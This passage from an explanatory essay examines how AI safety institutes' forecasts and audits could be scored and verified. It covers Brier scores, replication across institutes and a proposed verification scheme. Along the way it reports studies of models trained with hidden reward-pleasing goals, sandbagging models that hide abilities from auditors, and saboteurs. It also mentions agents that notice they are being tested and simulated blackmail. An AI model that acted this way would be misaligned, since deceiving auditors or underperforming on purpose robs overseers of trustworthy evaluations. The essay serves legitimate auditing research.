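| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,900 | 495 |

An assessor that understates every small risk by half could therefore work for centuries before the error showed in its record. Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the events are independent. One new way around safeguards may work on many models at once, so 20 forecasts could all fail together.

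The absence of catastrophes so far is also weak evidence of safety. If 30 models each had a 9.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none did would still be about 5%.

### Warnings can prevent the harm they predict

An AI safety warning, unlike a rain forecast, can influence the outcome it predicts, because developers respond to it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, explains that researchers call such predictions "performative".

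Suppose an institute warns that each of 100 weaknesses has a 30% chance of leading to a serious attack within a year. Developers then fix most of them, and the average chance falls to 3%. About three attacks happen instead of 30, so the institute's forecasts are too high by an average of about 27 percentage points, which is much the same record it would have if it had invented the warnings.

The institute could make its forecasts conditional, for example by giving a 30% chance of an attack if the developer releases the model unchanged. The forecast would then count only if the developer did so. But developers are most likely to ignore a warning when they have good reason to think it wrong, so the forecasts that counted would make the institute look less accurate than it was. There might also be very few of them. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI fixed every biological weapons weakness that the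 UK institute had found, so conditional forecasts about those weaknesses could not have been scored.

Checking whether a fix worked is often easier. An institute can state the probability that a second team will get past the repaired safeguard in 40 hours of trying, and find out within weeks whether the team succeeded.

### The model changes after the test

After an assessor finishes, the developer may retrain the model, change its filters or connect it to new tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want assessors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to expire automatically when an important condition is no longer met.

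If a model that passed in March causes harm in June, the assessor can blame an update, and may be right. Checking this requires a copy of the version the assessor tested, which developers do not always provide. METR could not test the internal model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had made it inaccessible.

A careless assessor can also use expiry conditions as an excuse. If every update cancelled a forecast, hardly any forecast would last long enough to be proved wrong. Someone other than the assessor should therefore decide whether a change was large enough to cancel the forecast.

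### What nobody can score

Because of these obstacles, nobody can usefully score a statement that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. Vague reassurances are also impossible to score. For example, after reviewing cybersecurity incidents in which Claude had misbehaved during hacking exercises, Anthropic called such behaviour "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", meaning use in which nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic gave no probability or period, so a dozen cases next year would not clearly contradict the statement.

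A good record on easier questions doesn't show that someone's long-term forecasts are reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate past records), answered questions about threats to humanity. Once 38 of the 172 questions had answers, the institute compared each person's accuracy with their views on long-term catastrophes and found that all the correlations were close to zero. So a government could not have used the short-term scores to decide whose long-term warnings to believe.

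An assessor can, however, break a catastrophe estimate into steps, some of which can be checked. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance that a model can help build a weapon, a 50% chance that somebody gets past the safeguards if it can, and a 1% chance that this person then carries out an attack. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% risk of an attack. Further tests can check the first two numbers, but not the third. If the third is really 10%, the risk is ten times higher, but the assessor's record on the first two won't show the error.

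### Forecasts of what models will be able to do

Forecasts of AI test scores are the easiest to check, because the actual scores are usually known within a year or two. They matter for safety because a government that expects a capability to arrive later than it does will prepare too late.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did, and experts gave an 8.6% chance. The 2.3% forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. However, the same advances drove all four results, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

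According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt found the same bias in an earlier experiment. He tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, and both AI experts and superforecasters guessed too low. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters did not.

By 2025, forecasts of AI progress had largely stopped erring in one direction. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted that year's progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on test scores but too low on AI companies' revenue. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that respondents expected a score of 88% on one test, while the best model reached 81%.

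The survey also shows why forecasts need exact dates. While it was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this score already beat the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The question was much easier for people who answered afterwards, because they could take the score into account.

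Forecasters in the same survey answered questions about whether OpenAI would give its models higher risk ratings by the end of 2025 than it had given o1-preview. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* calls the results on these questions "mixed". Risk ratings are closer to a safety assessment than a mathematics score is, but the developer sets them, so a forecaster can score well by correctly predicting the developer's judgement even if that judgement is wrong.

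Telling good forecasters from mediocre ones takes many questions. On one set of questions from 2024, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the general public 0.121. According to *Foresight Arena*, 50 rounds of forecasting give only marginal statistical power with scores in this range.

### Predictions about incidents

An assessor can also predict how many incidents of a certain kind will happen by a certain date. The main difficulty is that when incidents are rare, an institute can score well by predicting every year that none will happen. In the 2022 tournament, which included questions about biological and nuclear weapons, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

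Incidents that happen several times a year make better forecasting questions. An institute could state the chance that, by the end of June, at least five companies will report an AI agent breaking out of its test environment. But the count would depend on what companies chose to disclose, and a new reporting law could double it even if the models stayed the same. The forecast should therefore specify which reports will count, such as those the law requires.

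### How far two assessors agree

A second assessor can repeat a measurement without waiting for anything to go wrong. Institutes did not repeat each other's measurements in their early cooperation. The US and UK institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

That autumn, three institutes gave the same tests to Llama 3.1 405B, a model with downloadable weights, so their results could be compared directly. The table shows their scores as percentages, taken from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

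| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, Singapore's first result was more than six points below the American one. The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer and how much text they let the model write. After Singapore's correction, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

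The reading scores differed because the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. The American team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt, while the other two used basic instructions. The American and British scores were 9.4 points apart, although each team stated a margin of error of 0.4 points or less. Those margins evidently did not include the effect of the method, which was more than 20 times as large.

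Grading causes further disagreement. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second exercise. AI graders' results at first looked similar across languages, but human experts who read the answers found errors, especially in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The experts also found that judgements could differ within a single language, despite detailed guides.

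The third exercise tested AI agents, which are even harder to grade. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the AI graders were usually more lenient than people when the two disagreed. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the AI graders classified the request as harmless. People also disagreed with one another, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

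For the hacking part of that exercise, the UK, Australia and the European AI Office changed one setting at a time on two models. The choice of test mattered most. Rewording the instructions made no significant difference. Making answers more random lowered one model's performance but not the other's. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process barely helped either. The UK institute has found that such limits matter for newer models, however, so assessors cannot assume that a setting that made little difference last year still makes little difference now.

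Chance and faulty test setups also affected the results. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier tasks on some attempts but not on others, so a single attempt at each would have been unreliable. Five attempts gave steadier results, but ten added little more. The instructions for one task named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. On another task, both models failed every time because they could not download a file. A second assessor using the same faulty setup would have got the same wrong score.

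Two assessors can also agree closely on how a model behaves in tests and both be wrong about how it behaves in use, because models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. In the English part of the third exercise, agents appeared to notice at least seven times that they were in a simulation.

### Models with planted flaws

Auditors can be tested on models with planted flaws. One team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and auditors who do not know the flaw try to find it. Their findings can then be checked against a known right answer, which real models lack. The organisers also choose how common flaws are in the test, so it can be run even if such flaws are rare in real models.

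In the best-known experiment, from Anthropic in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of pleasing the automated scorers used in training, even where those scorers were known to be wrong. They then gave the model to four teams. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. With only four teams, the experiment shows little about how much access helps, but the result fits the argument that access matters as much as skill.

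People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the model's hidden goal after the first attempt. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI auditors that can start afresh each time. They found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts when working alone, and in 42% when the system pooled the findings of many agents. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have raised their success rates.

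The UK institute ran a harder test with two partners. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities during tests, and a second team had to identify those two. The second team had 160 hours of staff time, then another 80 hours in which it was allowed to train the models. The table shows the probability it gave that each model was hiding abilities, with Brier scores calculated from those probabilities.

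| Model | Hiding abilities? | First verdict | Verdict after training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |
| Brier score | | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The auditors did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. They had even written that Cedar was the only model they would be confident in releasing. Being allowed to train the models helped them catch Cedar, but they then lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak.

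The rules of the game probably made the score worse. To win, the auditors had to assign a probability of at least 90% that a model was hiding its abilities if it was, and at most 50% if it was not. Nine of their ten verdicts are either 49% or between 91% and 96%, just past those thresholds, and Taylor and colleagues think the team likely exaggerated. The Brier score would have penalized exaggeration. The other team was also trying to fool the auditors, which an ordinary developer would not do. Five models are too few to estimate how often such audits fail.

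Auditors do much better when the model does not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic researcher correctly sorted three saboteurs from two harmless models within two hours. He put the probability of being a saboteur at more than 97% for each saboteur and less than 50% for each harmless model, so his Brier score was at most about 0.10. The AI auditor that helped him flagged only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarising thousands of conversations.

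*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest set of planted flaws so far, gives similar results for AI auditors. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. A small AI auditor found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts by talking to the model, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, even though it could make ten guesses each time. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. A score on planted flaws may therefore be a poor predictor of how well an auditor finds flaws that arise by accident.

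Grading an assessor with these tests would require a reasonable number of them. An assessor that found 18 of 20 planted flaws would have an observed success rate of 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The set should include harmless models, or an assessor could score perfectly by calling every model unsafe. It would also help to leave the tests unannounced, since auditors who know they are being tested look harder than usual.

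### Weaknesses found after release

Suppose an assessor finds 12 weaknesses before a model's release, and independent testers later find 10, of which 6 were on the assessor's list. If the two searches were independent, the assessor found about 60% of all the model's weaknesses. The model therefore had about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 weaknesses, eight more than the assessor reported.

The searches are rarely independent, because everybody finds the easiest weaknesses first. This increases the overlap and makes the assessor look more thorough than it was. But if the developer fixed the first 12 weaknesses before release, later testers can't find them again, and the overlap will be zero however good the assessor was, so the testers need a stored copy of the original model.

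Nobody seems to have published a comparison of this kind for an outside assessor, but the experience of one developer, Anthropic, shows why searching again is worthwhile. Anthropic found that models would resort to blackmail in some simulations, and later reported substantial progress on that test. It reports that researchers then tried a much wider range of simulated workplaces and found other harmful behaviour, so the good result on the old test had not shown that the underlying problem was gone.

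### A verification scheme

A public institute could combine these checks in four steps:

1. **State.** For every model it assesses, the institute writes a set of dated forecasts. Each one gives a probability, the exact version of the model, a deadline and the evidence that will decide the outcome. One might give a 40% chance that a second team will defeat the model's safeguards within 100 hours by the end of March.
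2. **Seal.** If a forecast would help attackers, the institute deposits it with a separate body and publishes only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text. Any later change to the text would produce a different code. The text should include some random characters, or outsiders could guess the wording and test their guesses against the code.
3. **Score.** On a fixed date each year, the separate body decides the outcomes and publishes the mean error, the Brier score and the number of forecasts it could not resolve. Staff with security clearance score the sealed forecasts, and the body publishes only their totals.
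4. **Backcheck.** The separate body picks some of the institute's measurements at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings, and has a second assessor repeat them on a stored copy of the model. It also slips in an occasional model with a planted flaw.

The backchecks need agreed settings. The first joint exercise shows that two honest institutes can get results nine points apart because they gave the model different instructions, and a checker who ignored this would mistake a difference in method for dishonesty. If the institute records its settings and the second assessor copies them, a large gap between their results becomes suspicious. Some repeats should still use different settings, to show how much the result depends on them.

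The scheme requires developers to keep old versions and let a second assessor use them. A government without a legal right of access would have to negotiate this with developers, who could refuse.

### How an institute could game the scheme

An institute could protect its record with vague forecasts such as "Serious misuse is unlikely", which is compatible with almost any outcome. The separate body should therefore seal a forecast only if two people working independently would judge it the same way against a range of imagined outcomes. This would remove the worst wording but not every dispute, since reviewers in the joint exercises disagreed even when they had detailed guides.

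It is harder to stop easy questions from inflating an institute's score. Suppose an institute gives 50% to each of ten events that are hard to predict, and five happen. It has shown no skill, and its Brier score is 0.25. If it adds 90 events that plainly won't happen and gives them 0%, its Brier score improves to 0.025. Its skill score rises from 0 to 0.47, because the base rate for all 100 events is only 5%. To correct for this, the separate body should write most of the questions and put the same ones to several assessors. It should also compare their scores with the score from always forecasting no change, which beat most individuals in the 2022 tournament.

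An institute that seals its forecasts may be tempted to publish only the accurate ones. It could seal one forecast giving an event a 90% chance and another giving it 10%, then open whichever turned out better. To prevent this, the separate body should number every forecast on the day it receives it and score all of them. If the institute refuses to open a forecast, the body should score it 1, the worst possible score.

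An institute could also cause the outcome it predicted. If it predicted an 80% chance that somebody would find a new weakness by June, its own staff could look for one in May. Weaknesses found by its staff should not count when the prediction is checked.

### Who publishes such a record now

No AI institute appears to regularly publish scores of its forecasts against outcomes. The UK institute publishes test results and has reported some of its own failures, including the poor verdicts in Taylor and colleagues' experiment. But one experiment does not show how reliable its routine assessments are. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for public analysis of the quality of auditors' work.

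Organisations outside government already use parts of the scheme. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a contest between AI systems and professional forecasters that uses fixed periods and a single scoring rule. The organisers hide the professionals' forecasts so that the AI systems can't copy them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* still lists cancelled and settled questions, so readers can see the whole record.

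The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, grades its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Most assessors offer less than this, but the publisher both chooses the questions and judges the results. The tally also doesn't include probabilities, so readers can't tell whether getting 48% fully right is a good result. It would be poor if the authors had thought each prediction 90% likely, but good if they had thought each 30% likely.
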